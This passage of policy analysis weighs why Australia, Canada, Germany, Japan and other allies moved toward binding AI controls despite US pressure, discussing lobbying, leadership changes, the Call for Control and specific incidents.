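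The explanation that allied governments copied Washington was never well supported, and it does not fit what they did here. A government copying Washington would have waited and then sought a voluntary accord of its own. Australia, Canada and Germany instead signed a demand for mandatory testing before the US accord existed, and Japan began to draft duties with penalties.

Twenty countries spoke out while American pressure continued, including Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States. This suggests that the pressure was not the main cause of allies' move towards competitiveness. But signing carried little risk, and Canada still plans no law to match. Australia's planned regulator and Japan's draft are riskier challenges to American policy, because they would bind American companies.

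If governments feared falling behind, we would expect them to keep putting growth first, and they did keep talking about growth. At the Dublin summit in November, von der Leyen, who had signed the Call for Control, reported that 37% of EU businesses had used AI in 2025. In Finland, which had helped to launch the Call, 66% had. These governments evidently thought they could adopt AI quickly and still control its most dangerous forms, so fear of falling behind may explain their spending better than their reluctance to regulate.

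Lobbying explains more than one might expect. When AI executives called for slower development in September, they removed the main commercial argument against controls, and governments may simply have listened to the same people as in 2025. But companies did not ask Australia for a regulator with large penalties, and some were still arguing against parts of Japan's draft in November.

Changes of leader explain little. Carney and Albanese both dropped binding rules in 2025 and later signed the Call, while Britain's new prime minister did not sign it.

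None of the four explanations includes the incidents. Australia and Japan, the governments that moved furthest, each had their own reasons. Australia was responding to the Medicare breach, and Japan to Claude Mythos and to companies that would not answer official inquiries. Researchers who study policy diffusion would call this learning, except that the two governments learned from events and not from American policy.

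Chatham House called Britain "noticeably absent" from the Call in September, and the next month Solomon, on a visit to London, was calling for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. The three allies that had signed Technology Prosperity Deals the previous autumn, Britain, Japan and South Korea, were all missing from the first list of signatories. Their absence would fit an effort to accommodate Washington, but three cases are few, France stayed out without any such deal, and Japan was drafting penalties for American companies within weeks. The governments that signed deals may simply have been those that already cared most about relations with Washington. Finding out whether the deals kept any of them from signing the Call would require the advice that officials gave their ministers that September, which governments seldom publish.
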